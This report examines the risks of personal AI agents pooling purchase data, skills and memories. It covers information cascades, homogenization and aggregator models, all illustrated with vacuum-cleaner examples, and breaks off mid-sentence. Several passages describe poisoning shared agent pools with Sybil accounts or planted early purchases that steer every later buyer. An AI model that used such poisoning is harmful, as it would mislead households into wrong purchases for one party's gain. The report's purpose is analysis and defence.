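# Risks when personal AI agents pool what they learn about products and preferences

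## What it means for personal agents to pool their learning

A personal agent is an AI system that acts for one user and keeps a memory of that user's history and wishes. By the end of 2026, such agents were running household errands. OpenAI calls its agents "dots". In a typical case from its December 2026 announcement, *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT*, the agent notices that a television the user bought a few weeks ago now costs $300 less, checks the shop's price-match policy, and starts a refund request once the user approves. Subscribers in the United States can also complete purchases inside ChatGPT, again with their approval (Ortiz, *Dots opens up*, 2026).

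Memory makes these agents personal. OpenAI's *Dreaming*, published in June 2026, describes a background process that goes through a user's past conversations and keeps an up-to-date summary of preferences, projects and constraints. In one demonstration, a diver asks what to buy for automatic flash exposure underwater. With memory, ChatGPT names a flash trigger that fits the camera, housing and strobe lights the diver already owns, instead of the long compatibility checklist covering every major brand that it gives without memory. Hornstein's *A Startup Emerges From Stealth With Highly Personalized AI* reports that Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, also takes notes on its user's preferences and feedback.

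A memory of one user has a limit, which *Toward Personal Intelligence Through Cooperative Observation* (Talebirad, Redman and colleagues, 2026) states as the inequality I(S; A) ≤ I(S; H). The agent's action A can carry no more information about the user's current state S than the agent's history H contains. An agent can only learn about its user through that user's history, though it can get general knowledge about products from anywhere. The diver's agent may know the diver very well and still have no experience of how a particular trigger holds up in salt water, but other people's agents might.

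Pooling is a way to fill that second gap. A pool is any data store, count or model that many users' agents contribute to and draw on. A contribution is what one agent adds, and an aggregation rule is the procedure for combining contributions into one shared result. But pooling could also lead agents to copy one another, make different households' purchases more alike, or give a manufacturer an easy way to steer thousands of buyers at once.

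Vacuum cleaners are a realistic example. MK's *Your AI agent will run your errands* describes a consultant in Bengaluru whose agent already vacuums chosen rooms on request. Suppose 100 households each have an agent choosing between vacuum cleaners A and B. A suits the 80 homes without pets, and B suits the 20 with them. If every agent chooses well, the households buy 80 As and 20 Bs.

### Four kinds of pool

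The simplest pool collects purchases or star ratings, and its aggregation rule is a count or an average. Suppose all 100 households have tried both machines and give five stars to the one that suits them and two to the other. A averages 4.4 stars and B averages 2.6. Both averages are accurate, but an agent that buys the higher-rated machine will choose the wrong one for every household with a pet. Splitting the ratings by pet ownership fixes this, since B averages five stars among households with pets. The ratings can be split this way only if each contribution recorded whether the household had a pet.

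Text can include the reasons that a tally leaves out. An agent can write down a lesson ("check the size of the dust bin if there is a dog") or a skill, which is a reusable file of instructions for a kind of task. Other agents load the file when a similar task comes up. The aggregation rule for text is often a language model that reads many contributions and writes one document.

*SkillClaw* (Ma, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes a pool of this sort built at Alibaba for agents like OpenClaw, an open-source personal agent that people run on their own machines. Each session's record contains the user's request, every action the agent took, every error message or tool result, and the final answer. The agents upload these records to a central server, which groups them by the skill used in the session and keeps a separate group for sessions that used none. A language model then reads the successes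 and failures for each skill together and refines the skill, creates a new one, or makes no change if there is too little evidence. Overnight, the system runs the old and new versions on tasks from that day, and a model compares the outcomes. If the new version does better, every user's agent has it the next morning.

In one case, a user wants to buy a phone that meets seven conditions, including a Chinese maker, satellite communication, a 2024 release and a battery of at least 5,400 mAh. The original agent often stopped at the first plausible candidate. The revised skill has the agent check each condition against authoritative sources, such as official product pages, and tell the user if no phone meets them all. In a simulation with eight users over six days, scores on search and retrieval tasks rose from 22.7% to 34.6%.

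Ma and colleagues argue that a pool run this way does not get worse over time, because only improvements pass the nightly test. That is true of the average the test measures, but some households can still do worse. For example, a vacuum-buying skill that picks at random satisfies 50 of the 100 households. A candidate that always recommends A satisfies 80 and passes the test, but the number of satisfied pet households falls from ten to zero.

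Uploading whole session records also exposes any private material they contain. *FederatedSkill* (Yang, Yao and colleagues, 2026) keeps the records on the user's side. Each agent reviews its own sessions and writes a patch containing skill files to add or edit, files to delete, the agent's task score, and a one-sentence explanation of the change. Only the patch goes to the server, where another agent compares everyone's patches and prepares a separate skill library for each user. In an audit of 1,123 sensitive items from the session records, 5.08% appeared in the patches, against 52% in ordinary summaries of the same sessions. On five families of tasks, the separate libraries beat a single shared one by 9.8 to 12.2 percentage points, depending on the model. But the three test agents differed in their underlying models, not in their users' tastes, so the result is little evidence of how well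 separate libraries handle differing preferences about pets and noise. The design assumes that every contributor is honest.

A pool can instead consist of the numbers inside a model. Federated learning trains a shared model from updates computed on users' devices, without collecting their raw data. McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016), in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*, introduced both the term and its best-known aggregation rule, federated averaging. In each round the server sends the current model to a random selection of devices. Each device trains its copy on local data and returns the result, and the server takes a weighted average. When every device takes part, the rule is:

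w(t+1) = Σₖ (nₖ / n) · wₖ(t+1)

Here wₖ(t+1) stands for the model weights that device k sends back, nₖ for the number of training examples on that device, and n for the total number of examples on all devices. In a toy version, the model has a single weight that favours A when negative and B when positive. If the 80 homes without pets each return −1, the 20 pet homes each return +1, and all hold equal amounts of data, the average is −0.6 and every agent favours A. A model that takes pet ownership as an input can learn both answers over repeated rounds. In either case, heavy users have more influence because updates are weighted by the amount of data. The average can also be computed without knowing who sent each update. McMahan and colleagues count that as a privacy advantage, but it makes it harder to keep provenance, the record of the contributors and evidence behind a shared item.

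Many personal agents share a base model, the large language model they run on, before they exchange any ratings. OpenAI launched dots on one such model, GPT-6 Astra, according to *OpenAI Unveils Dots, a Paid Work-Focused AI Agent, at Dev Day* (2026). A base model is a pool only in a loose sense, because agents draw on it at every step but users' experience enters it slowly or not at all, depending on whether the provider trains later versions on their conversations. Still, if the model is wrong about vacuum cleaners, the error reaches all 100 households at once, even though none of them contributed it. When Yang and colleagues ran three agents on the same base model, six of the 20 task families scored zero with or without shared skills. They attributed this to the limits of the model's ability. Five of them also scored zero with every other model in the study, so the tasks may have been too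 hard.

### Facts and preferences

It also matters whether the pool holds facts about products or users' preferences. "A's battery lasts 40 minutes" is true for everyone, so one careful test can save 99 other households from repeating it. "Noise matters more than suction" describes the user whose agent wrote it, and is an error when copied into another user's memory.

Hu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Others, Acting for You*, built a system called ShareMem around this distinction. In their office example, a coding procedure may be useful to every employee, but one employee's preferred naming convention may not be. Shared entries in ShareMem describe how to do a task and which preferences to look up, and the receiving user's own memory supplies the actual preferences. In a test on personal services such as delivery and travel, this arrangement raised average task success by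 about 1.8 percentage points over local memory alone. A shared entry for vacuum cleaners might include instructions to compare battery life with floor area and then find out about pets and noise, but the agent would not share what it found out beyond the household.

Real contributions are harder to sort into facts and preferences. "B picks up pet hair better than A" is true for all 100 households, although only 20 have any use for it. "A is the better machine" reflects the circumstances of 80 homes, even though it is worded as a fact. A two-star rating for B might mean that the motor is weak or that the reviewer hates noise, and once the rating is averaged with others, nobody can tell which.

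Sharing only facts does not remove the risk either, since some of them will be wrong. Kerner (2026), in *Tencent's Team Memory shares AI agent memory across a team*, points out that a wrong fact in a shared memory affects the whole team, whereas in a private memory it makes one person repeat an explanation.

### Herding, homogenization and poisoning

Herding means copying others' choices and giving less weight to one's own evidence. Suppose a household with two dogs tries vacuum A, and its agent notes that A left hair on the carpet. The agent then sees that 15 of the last 16 buyers chose A, and buys it anyway.

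Yang and colleagues recorded something close to this in a data-matching task. One agent had received from a peer a table of field names covering four earlier subject areas. When a new task on data-centre hardware called for specific names, the agent used generic ones in the style of the table and failed. Another agent, which had never received the table, took the right names from the task description and succeeded. The two agents ran on different base models, which may also have affected the results, but the first agent did rely on borrowed experience over the evidence in its own task description.

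Homogenization means that different users' choices become more similar. A simple measure is the chance that two households picked at random own the same model of vacuum cleaner. If 80 households own model A and 20 own model B, that chance is about 68%, and if everyone buys A, it is 100%. This is different from one user's choices becoming narrower. A family might buy the same brand for 20 years while its neighbours all buy different ones, and choices across the street would still be varied.

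Poisoning means adding contributions designed to make the pool produce a result the contributor wants. The maker of B could open 30 accounts that look like independent households and have each report that A's battery dies after ten minutes. Accounts or agents that look independent but belong to one party are called Sybil identities.

One of these problems can lead to another, as when fake early purchases set off honest copying, but each can also occur alone. For example, herding can occur without homogenization or poisoning. Suppose the agents form two circles of 50, with ten pet homes in each. One circle copies an early buyer of A and the other copies an early buyer of B, so half of the 100 households end up with the wrong machine. Nobody has lied, and the chance that two random households own the same machine has dropped from 68% to about 50%.

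Homogenization can come from good information. If A's maker gives it a new brush that handles pet hair as well as B does, and honest test results spread through the pool, all 100 agents may weigh everything they know and correctly buy A.

To illustrate poisoning, suppose the false battery reports mislead the agents of ten homes without pets. Purchases shift to 70 As and 30 Bs, and similarity falls to about 58%. Those ten agents relied on a false measurement that they had no evidence against, rather than copying anyone's choice. Screening for fake accounts might have protected them, but it would not help the two circles.

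### How much pooling exists today

Most of what a consumer's agent learns stays with that consumer. *When Single-User-Oriented LLM-based Assistants Involve Others* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reviews 58 studies and describes assistants whose personalization and authority often center on one user, even when other people are involved. The large exception is the base model, which agents already share on a huge scale.

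Talebirad and colleagues note that communities around OpenClaw-style agents also share skills. But Ma and colleagues describe users mostly picking skills from a central hub and installing them by hand, and a fix that one agent works out rarely lasts beyond the session. Tencent's Team Memory, which went into beta in August 2026, pools chat history, code and documents within a team, and cq offers a commons for lessons from coding agents.

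Pools that automatically share experience between the agents of unrelated consumers are still at the research stage. SkillClaw was tested with eight simulated users, FederatedSkill with three agents, and ShareMem on benchmarks. No large public study appears to have followed a consumer pool in use. Evidence on herding, homogenization and poisoning is therefore indirect and comes from theory, experiments with people and AI agents, recommender systems, and deliberate attacks on shared models and memories.

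## Cascade theory and why copying earlier choices can fail

Two papers from 1992 explain how a crowd can settle on the wrong choice even when everyone in it reasons correctly. *A Simple Model of Herd Behavior* (Banerjee, 1992) gives the example of 100 people choosing between two neighbouring restaurants. Everyone starts out believing there is a 51% chance that restaurant A is better and a 49% chance that B is. Each person also has a private tip, and all the tips are equally reliable. Ninety-nine tips favour B, but the one person whose tip favours A arrives first and eats there. The second person's tip for B cancels out the first person's tip for A, so she follows the initial odds and also chooses A. She would have chosen A whatever her tip was, so the third person learns nothing from her choice and faces the same decision. All 100 people eat at A, even though their combined tips make it almost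 certain that B is better.

Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch (1992) independently arrived at the same idea in *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades*. They define an information cascade as starting when each agent in a sequence, from that point on, copies earlier choices regardless of its own evidence.

### How a cascade starts

Suppose for now that none of the households buying vacuum cleaners has a pet. A is the right machine for all of them, but nobody knows this yet, and both machines seem equally likely to be right. Each household's agent has some private evidence, such as what it learned from a short trial in a shop. The evidence points to the right machine with probability p and to the wrong one with probability q = 1 − p, independently of everyone else's. The agents choose one after another, and each can see what earlier households bought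 but not their evidence.

The first agent follows its own evidence, which the second agent can infer from the purchase. If the second agent's evidence agrees, it buys the same machine. If the evidence conflicts, the two sides balance, and in this version the second agent follows its own evidence. So the first two purchases reveal exactly what both households knew.

If the first two households both bought machine A, the third agent buys A even when its own trial favoured B, because two trials outweigh one. The fourth agent therefore learns nothing from the third's purchase, and it and every later agent are in the same position as the third. If the first two households bought different machines, their evidence cancels out and the third agent relies on its own trial.

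The chance of a wrong cascade, W, follows from looking at the purchases in pairs. Both trials in a pair are wrong with probability q², and a wrong cascade begins. They disagree with probability 2pq, and the process starts again:

W = q² + 2pq · W

W = q² / (1 − 2pq) = q² / (p² + q²)

*Observational Learning with Fake Agents* (Poojary and Berry, 2020) gives the same formula. At p = 0.7 it comes to 0.09 / 0.58, or about 16%. Copying does help, since a household that ignored everyone else would be wrong 30% of the time. But if 101 households pooled their raw trial results and followed the majority, they would be wrong only about once in 77,000 cases. A cascade leaves nearly all of that evidence unused because it starts after three or four purchases on average, and has a 99% chance of starting by the tenth.

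The exact figure depends on what an agent does when the evidence is evenly balanced. Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch assume it flips a coin, which raises the chance of a wrong cascade at p = 0.7 to about 25%, because some of the purchases that look like evidence were decided by coin flips. They also point out that an agent needs only the difference between the two sales totals, not the full history, so a pool that publishes only a running tally can still produce a cascade.

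Because so much depends on the first few buyers, the same products can have very different levels of success. *Information Cascades and Social Learning*, a survey of the field by Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues (2021), connects this to an experiment in which song rankings differed widely between separate copies of one music market.

The survey also describes two small changes that make matters worse. One is to give the first household slightly better evidence than the rest, say 71% reliable instead of 70%. The second agent and all later ones then copy the first household's choice, so the whole street is wrong 29% of the time instead of 16%. A pool that marks one contributor as slightly more trustworthy could have the same effect.

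The other change is to make gathering evidence take some effort, however little. Once the first household has bought A, a single trial can at most leave the second agent indifferent between A and the alternative, so it has no reason to run one. Every household copies the first, so there is a 30% chance that they all choose the wrong product. This seems a realistic worry for personal agents, since research takes time and computing power, while looking up a popular choice takes almost none.

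Agents that copy can even choose worse than they would with no pool. Suppose the pool records the first purchase incorrectly 10% of the time. An agent that copies the record is right 66% of the time, compared with 70% if it ran its own trial. It will still copy if the trial costs more than the extra four percentage points of accuracy are worth to it.

The same mathematics can be applied to language models in place of shoppers. *Interacting Large Language Model Agents. Interpretable Models and Social Learning (2024)* proves that a sequence of language-model agents herds after a finite number of steps, with each agent taking the same action regardless of its private observation. The theorem applies to agents that combine evidence by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating probabilities, which real language models may not do.

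### Planted first reports

A manufacturer can exploit the influence of early purchases by faking them. Suppose the maker of B plants one fake purchase at the start, and later agents believe it is genuine. With probability 0.3, the next household's trial is also wrong, and a cascade on B begins. With probability 0.7, its trial is right, the two purchases cancel out, and the usual 16% risk of a wrong cascade applies from there. The total risk is 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.155, or about 41%. Two fake purchases at the start make a wrong cascade certain, so the maker of B would need only two fake accounts rather than 30 if it could get them in first.

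Poojary and Berry studied buyers who know that some purchases of B are fake and how common the fakes are. These buyers give a purchase of B slightly less weight than a purchase of A, so after one purchase of each they lean towards A, and one more purchase of A starts a cascade. When B is the worse machine and p = 0.7, very rare fakes lower B's chance of winning from about 16% to 14%. If the maker plants more fakes, the chance rises again, with sudden drops along the way.

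But if B really is the better machine, the same discount cuts its chance of winning from 84% to 75%. The model also assumes that buyers know the exact share of fakes, which an agent reading a pool of anonymous contributions may have no good way to estimate.

### Sharing evidence and sharing verdicts

The same two planted reports, which are certain to mislead everyone in a sequence of purchases, would do little harm in a pool of raw trial results, because each honest household's evidence still counts. If two of 101 results are false and the other 99 are honest, the majority is wrong about once in 27,000 cases.

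This is the difference between sharing evidence and sharing verdicts. "A left no dust on a hard floor in our trial" is evidence that another agent can add to its own. "We bought A" is a verdict, which may reflect the buyer's own evidence, someone else's, or nothing new. According to the survey, an agent that sees all earlier signals becomes almost certain to choose correctly as the sequence grows, but an agent that sees only earlier actions never exceeds a fixed level of accuracy.

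Some verdicts let later agents recover the evidence behind them. Banerjee describes a case in which each person estimates an unknown average, using one private measurement and everyone's earlier estimates. With vacuum cleaners, each agent might post its best guess of A's battery life in minutes. Later agents can work out every household's own measurement from how far each guess moved, and the guesses converge on the true figure. A purchase reveals much less, because an agent that is 51% sure of A and one that is 99% sure both buy A.

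Outcomes can also be uninformative if they are not linked to the choices that produced them. *Sequential Social Learning from Outcomes* (Danenberg and Wolitzky, 2026) studies people who see how things turned out for others but not what those others chose. Suppose a pool records whether each household was satisfied but, for privacy, leaves out which machine it bought. If most agents pick the right machine, most households will be satisfied whether that machine is A or B, so the satisfaction rate does not show which one to buy.

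Danenberg and Wolitzky find that better private evidence can make this problem worse. When private evidence is weak, everyone acts on what is publicly known, so an outside observer can guess what they bought and learn from how the purchases turned out. Stronger evidence makes the purchases harder to guess. Long-run results are therefore good with very weak private evidence, worse with stronger evidence, and good again once the evidence is so strong that nobody needs the pool. Personal agents may each know a great deal that the others do not, which is a reason for their pool to store each choice together with its outcome.

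### Counting the same evidence twice

Written lessons look more like evidence than purchases do, but summarizing them can hide how little evidence supports them. Suppose one household tries both machines and its agent writes a lesson recommending A. Four other agents read the lesson and write their own versions without testing anything. A sixth agent, or a language model that compiles the pool, then reads five recommendations that are all based on one household's test.

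One trial at p = 0.7 gives odds of 7 to 3 that A is the right machine. If the reader treats the five lessons as independent trials, it raises those odds to the fifth power and gets about 69 to 1, or 98.6% confidence. The correct figure is still 70%, because all five lessons come from the same trial. If the resulting summary goes back into the pool as a new contribution, the next summary will count the original trial again.

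Correlation neglect is economists' term for treating related reports as independent. *Epistemic Sybil Resistance (2026)* simulates it with many reports that descend from a single piece of evidence. As the number of reports grows, a rule that treats them as independent quickly scores worse on a measure that penalizes confident mistakes. The simulation assumes the reports are dependent, so it shows how damaging the error would be but not how often language models make it.

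*Language-model agents' beliefs can be manipulated via truthful evidence in open channel (2026)* provides some direct evidence of this problem in language models. In an experiment where agents read a shared feed, acceptance of a rumour stayed above 50% under majority voting, and even when a judge with access to the original material reviewed the agents' conclusions. Different explanations can all depend on one unverified connection, and each retelling makes the agreement easier to see and the common source harder to find. The paper suggests that summaries should record which pieces of evidence support a conclusion and which connections an agent added. This provenance would let a reader see that five recommendations came from one trial.

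Double counting can happen without dishonesty, but fake accounts would make it worse. If 30 fake accounts (Sybil identities) each paraphrased the same genuine trial without inventing any facts, a pool that tallies contributions would count that trial 30 times.

### What can break a cascade

A cascade rests on very little evidence, so a little new evidence can break it. Suppose 90 households have bought B by copying earlier choices. An agent that understands the process knows that B's lead in the pool amounts to only two trials, because the later purchases added no evidence. If someone publishes an independent test that favours A, and it is only as reliable as a household trial, B's lead shrinks to one trial. The next agent then goes back to using its own evidence. The street still has about a 41% chance of returning to B, but it now has a better than even chance of recovering.

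Repeated public tests work much better than a single one. For sequences of 1,000 people at p = 0.75, Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch calculate that the correct cascade is in progress at the end 81% of the time without tests. An average of one test per sequence raises this to 86%, and an average of ten raises it to 98%.

Correlation neglect removes this protection. An agent that mistakes 90 copied purchases for 90 separate trials will give little weight to a single test that contradicts them. The survey describes models of this kind, in which people become more confident in a wrong answer as the herd grows. So a pool that shows only purchases may recover from a mistake quite easily if the agents reading it know that most buyers were copying, but the mistake may last if they don't.

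Strong private evidence can also break a cascade. In *Pathological Outcomes of Observational Learning*, Smith and Sørensen (2000) extended the 1992 models to a much wider range of cases. According to the survey, they showed that the outcome depends on whether private evidence has a maximum strength. If no household's trial can ever be more than 70% reliable, everyone stops using their own evidence once the pool becomes slightly more convincing than that. If private evidence is "unbounded", meaning that a household will occasionally have evidence arbitrarily close to conclusive, there is always some chance that an agent will defy the crowd. Later agents know that it must have had a strong reason, so in the long run everyone chooses correctly.

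However, the long run may be very long, and nobody can tell from data whether extremely strong evidence is very rare or does not exist. The result also fails if getting evidence takes even a small fixed amount of money or effort, because agents eventually stop looking. It therefore gives limited reassurance about a group as small as 100 households buying a vacuum cleaner.

### Households with different needs

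So far every household has wanted the same machine. Now suppose one in five has a pet. Everyone knows that one machine is quiet and the other is good with pet hair, but not which is which. Households without pets want the quiet one, and households with pets want the other. Each household's trial is still right 70% of the time.

If the pool records whether each buyer has a pet, purchases still reveal the buyers' evidence and the risk of a wrong cascade stays at 16%. Without that record, a purchase of A could come from a home without a pet that thinks A is quiet or from a pet home that thinks it is noisy, so it is only a 62% reliable sign that A is the quiet one (0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.3). Two matching purchases still outweigh a household's own trial, so the same formula applies with 0.62 in place of 0.7, and the risk rises to 27%. In a wrong cascade, every later home without a pet buys the machine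 for pet hair, and every later pet home buys the quiet one.

If half the households had pets, purchases would reveal nothing. Smith and Sørensen call a related outcome "confounded learning". Beliefs settle at a point where no one can draw a clear lesson from past choices, and buyers of each type continue to split between the two options indefinitely. They also find that each type of buyer can form its own herd. The households on the street would want this, provided that each type settled on the right machine.

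Differences in taste can also help. The survey cites work by Goeree, Palfrey and Rogers on buyers whose tastes vary continuously, over a range wide enough that someone is always near the borderline and decides based on private evidence. Purchases therefore stay informative, and buyers eventually learn how good the product is. Learning is harder when buyers fall into a few sharply different groups, such as homes with pets and homes without.

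### Products that nobody tries

Cascades waste evidence that households already have, but a pool can also fail because nobody produces the evidence. Suppose the pool contains hundreds of honest reports showing that A satisfies 80% of households. A new machine, C, would satisfy 90%, but agents expect an unknown machine to satisfy about 70%. Each agent therefore buys A, which is the best choice for its own user given what it knows. The pool never receives any reports on C, so the 70% estimate never changes.

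The survey describes a starker version in which everyone sees every result and the results involve no chance. One option pays either 1 or −1, and the other pays either 2 or −2. If early evidence favours the first option and it turns out to pay 1, people may keep choosing it and never discover that the other would have paid 2. Sharing evidence instead of verdicts does not solve this, because there is no evidence about the second option to share.

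Trying each product once is not enough either. Suppose one household buys A and another buys B, and from then on every agent buys the machine with the higher share of satisfied owners. There is a 4% chance that both of the first buyers have pets. The pool then shows 0% satisfaction for A and 100% for B, so the next agent buys B. Most later buyers of B are unhappy with it, but its score stays above zero, while A's score stays at zero because nobody buys A again. All 80 homes without pets end up with the wrong machine. Recording pet ownership would have helped here too.

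Mathematicians call this kind of problem a multi-armed bandit, after a row of slot machines with unknown payouts. An agent is "greedy" if it always picks the option that looks best so far. In *Bandit Social Learning*, Banihashem, Hajiaghayi and colleagues (2023) modelled shoppers who read reviews and choose in their own interest, without considering what later shoppers could learn. The model covered a wide range of attitudes to uncertainty, as long as each shopper's estimate stayed within a plausible range given the reviews, and learning failed severely for all of them. *Bandit Social Learning with Exploration Episodes* (2026) cites later work showing that greedy choice typically carries some chance of permanent failure.

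A personal agent that buys for the same user for years has more reason to experiment than a one-time shopper, because its user benefits from what it learns. But when several such agents can see one another's results, each has an incentive to leave the risk to the others. Unless the pool rewards an agent for trying product C, every agent can make sensible choices for its own user and none will try C.

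## Theory of a shared adviser that learns from those it advises

In the cascade models, agents learn by watching one another. When a server or a language model sends them a combined result instead, their next contributions reflect that result, so the pool partly learns from its own output. *How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge* (Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) models this loop mathematically.

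They start from the DeGroot model, a standard description of people who form opinions by averaging. Suppose 100 households want to know how many minutes A's battery lasts. Each agent measures it once, with some random error. After that, it only averages its own estimate with those of its contacts, round after round:

p(t+1) = T p(t)

Here p(t) is the list of all 100 estimates in round t, and Tᵢⱼ is the weight agent i gives to agent j. Each agent's weights add up to 1. All the estimates converge on one number if information can travel from every household to every other and the averaging does not follow a fixed cycle.

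The shared adviser, which Acemoglu and colleagues call an aggregator, adds a second equation and changes the first:

a(t+1) = ρ · a(t) + (1 − ρ) · Σᵢ αᵢ pᵢ(t)

pᵢ(t+1) = (1 − βᵢ) · Σⱼ Tᵢⱼ pⱼ(t) + βᵢ · a(t)

The aggregator publishes the estimate a(t). The training weights αᵢ set how much each household's estimate counts in a(t), and the aggregator's first estimate is the α-weighted average of the original measurements. Each round, the aggregator keeps a share ρ of its old estimate, so it updates slowly when ρ is high. Reliance, βᵢ, is the weight that agent i gives to the aggregator rather than to its contacts.

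The estimates still converge. The learning gap is the distance between the number they converge on and the plain average of the 100 original measurements, which is the efficient way to combine equally reliable evidence. The aggregator improves learning if this gap is smaller with it than without it.

### A case with badly chosen weights

Take a street where every agent gives equal weight to all 100 households. Without an aggregator, one round of averaging produces the plain average and the gap is zero. Now add an aggregator on which every household relies equally. The general solution then reduces to:

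final estimate = w · (aggregator's first estimate) + (1 − w) · (plain average)

w = β / (1 − ρ + β)

Suppose the plain average is 40 minutes, but the aggregator draws its data from ten heavy users whose measurements average 50. With β = 0.5 and ρ close to zero, w is one third and the street settles on 43.3 minutes. With ρ = 0.9, w is five sixths and the street settles on 48.3, because households move halfway towards the aggregator each round while the slow aggregator barely moves towards them. Slow updating therefore does not correct for badly chosen training weights, and in this case it increases the error.

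### The threshold for fast updating

The main theorem seems to point the other way, because it favours slow updating. It concerns a street with two groups, where homes of the same kind are h times as likely to be in contact as homes of different kinds. On the vacuum-cleaner street, the groups are the 80 homes without pets and the 20 with pets. If h = 10, a home without pets gives about 2% of its attention to pet homes, while a pet home gives 29% of its attention to homes without pets. Even with no aggregator, the larger group's measurements get 92% of the influence on the final estimate, more than the 80% justified by its share of the homes.

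An aggregator could correct this imbalance, but its designer will rarely know exactly how segregated the street is or which households will rely on the pool. Acemoglu and colleagues therefore ask for training weights that give a "robust" improvement, meaning that the same weights narrow the learning gap for every h in a given range and every combination of reliance levels in the two groups.

They prove that there is a threshold ρ* between 0 and 1 such that some range of training weights is robust if ρ is above it, but no range is, however narrow, if ρ is below it. Their proof places ρ* at 0.5 or higher. For convenience rather than necessity, the proof assumes that the range of h starts above twice the ratio of the group sizes and extends beyond 20 times that ratio. The theorem does not rule out a fast aggregator that works well on a street whose contacts and habits are already known.

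Their formulas show why robustness is so demanding. Let α now stand for the share of training weight on the 80 homes without pets. With ρ = 0.5 and h = 100, no single α makes the aggregator helpful in both of the following cases. If only pet homes use it, it helps only when α is below about 11%, because a higher α keeps giving them the larger group's current views. If the pet homes ignore it and the others rely on it almost completely, it helps only when α is above about 94%, because a lower α moves the street's views too far towards those of the pet homes.

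For values of h from 10 to 100, the threshold on this street is about 0.986, so the aggregator would have to keep more than 98% of its old estimate each time neighbours exchange views. At ρ = 0.99, α must be between roughly 71% and 77%, so even the proportional choice of 80% fails for some of these values of h. As ρ approaches 1, the acceptable range for α widens to 68%–92%.

Slow updating helps here because the outcome then depends mostly on the aggregator's first estimate, which is the same regardless of who talks to whom afterwards. This dependence on the first estimate is also why the ten heavy users did so much damage.

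Acemoglu and colleagues find that, when reliance is equal and fairly low in both groups, giving extra weight to the smaller group (an α below one half) helps only at intermediate levels of segregation. It over-corrects on a well-mixed street, and on a very segregated one the groups have too little contact to limit the aggregator's influence. On this street, giving the larger group more than about 94% of the training weight always makes learning worse.

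### One aggregator or several

The results are more encouraging for aggregators that each handle one topic. Suppose homes without pets have evidence about noise, pet homes have evidence about pet hair, and everyone wants to know about both. In the model, the street's final belief on each topic has a score from 0 to 1, where 1 matches the informed group's evidence and 0 matches the other group's blank starting estimate.

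With no aggregator and h = 10, the street scores 0.92 on noise and 0.08 on pet hair. The two scores always add up to 1 because the same pattern of influence applies to both topics. They also add up to 1 under a global aggregator that uses one set of training weights and the same reliance for both topics, so raising the pet hair score lowers the noise score by the same amount.

A local aggregator learns about its topic only from the group that has the evidence. Acemoglu and colleagues prove that two local aggregators improve both scores, provided each group relies more on the aggregator for its own topic than the other group does. The two scores then add up to more than 1, so replacing the local aggregators with a single global one makes learning worse on at least one topic. For example, if ρ = 0.5 and reliance is 0.6 for the informed group and 0.3 for the other, the scores rise to 0.98 for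 noise and 0.77 for pet hair.

Part of this advantage comes from how the comparison is set up. The local design is built using knowledge of which homes have evidence on each topic, while the global average counts an uninformed home as a zero instead of a missing value. A single pool that let agents leave topics blank, or used different weights for each topic, might recover much of the benefit.

### When everyone uses the most accurate adviser

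A shared adviser can leave its users worse off even if it never learns from them. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) studies two firms that each hire one person from the same candidates. Each firm can use its own evaluator or a more accurate algorithm available to both. The paper shows that each firm can do better by using the algorithm, whatever the other does, even though both would hire better people on average if neither used it.

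In a household version, two agents each need to book a repairer for a broken vacuum cleaner. Three repairers each have one free slot. Two are good and hard to tell apart, and one is bad. The agents book in random order, and each takes the highest-ranked repairer on its list who is still available.

An agent doing its own research ranks the bad repairer first 10% of the time, second 40% of the time and last 50% of the time. A shared adviser does better, ranking it first 2% of the time, second 36% and last 62%. If both agents use the adviser, they take the top two names on the same list, so one household gets the bad repairer 38% of the time.

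If both agents do their own research, the first to book makes a mistake 10% of the time. When it doesn't, the second makes one 30% of the time, either because its list has the bad repairer first or because the first agent has already booked the good repairer at the top. The chance of at least one mistake is 10% + 0.9 × 30% = 37%, slightly lower than with the superior adviser. The second agent benefits from making its own judgement, because both names on a shared list come from the same one.

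Neither agent has a reason to return to its own research, though. If one did so while the other kept using the adviser, its household's risk would rise from 19% to 19.7%. If both were doing their own research, each household's risk would be 18.5%, but one agent could cut its household's risk to 10% by switching to the adviser.

The effect is small here, as it is in some of Kleinberg and Raghavan's examples. In one, with three candidates and normally distributed errors, the quality of hires is about 4% lower. In another, with three firms, the average value of a hire is 0.551 with the shared algorithm and 0.552 without it. The effect disappears under one standard model of ranking errors. Under another, with 15 candidates, sharing a ranking can be better than using an equally accurate independent one.

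Kleinberg, Sinanaj and Tardos (2026) show in *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* that the loss is limited in a more general model with any number of firms and advisers. When each firm chooses its adviser in its own interest, total quality is at least half of what the best combination of advisers would achieve. The guarantee requires each adviser to be more likely to rank any two candidates in the right order than the wrong one. If there is no limit on how biased advisers can be, the loss can be arbitrarily large.

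All of this depends on competition for something scarce. This could apply to repair appointments, rental flats or a handful of discounted machines, but a shop can usually sell the same model of vacuum cleaner to all 100 households. Then a more accurate adviser improves the average result, and the danger is that everyone makes the same mistake. Suppose no one has a pet, a household's own research finds the right machine 80% of the time and a shared adviser finds it 90% of the time. On average, 90 households get the right machine with the adviser, compared with 80 without it. But there is a 10% chance that all 100 get the wrong one. If they research independently, the chance that at least half get the wrong one is less than one in a billion.

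### Buyers who know that others share an adviser

An agent that sees a run of identical purchases may be able to adjust for the chance that the buyers relied on a common source. *AI in Information Cascades* (Wang, 2026) adds a shared AI adviser to the 1992 cascade model. Some buyers see the same recommendation from the adviser, and the rest have independent evidence. Buyers can't tell which kind of buyer made a purchase, but they know how common each kind is and how reliable its information is.

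Suppose half the buyers follow the adviser and the rest rely on their own trials, and that the adviser and each trial are right 70% of the time. The first two households buy A. An observer who treats the purchases as independent would be 84.5% sure that A is the right machine. An observer who allows for the chance that both households followed the same recommendation would be only 79% sure. If everyone followed the adviser, an observer should be 70% sure, no matter how many households in a row bought A.

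This discount can delay a cascade and give later buyers more chances to use their own evidence. Against that, a shared recommendation makes long runs more common in the first place. Wang finds that the balance depends on the adviser's accuracy and how many buyers use it:

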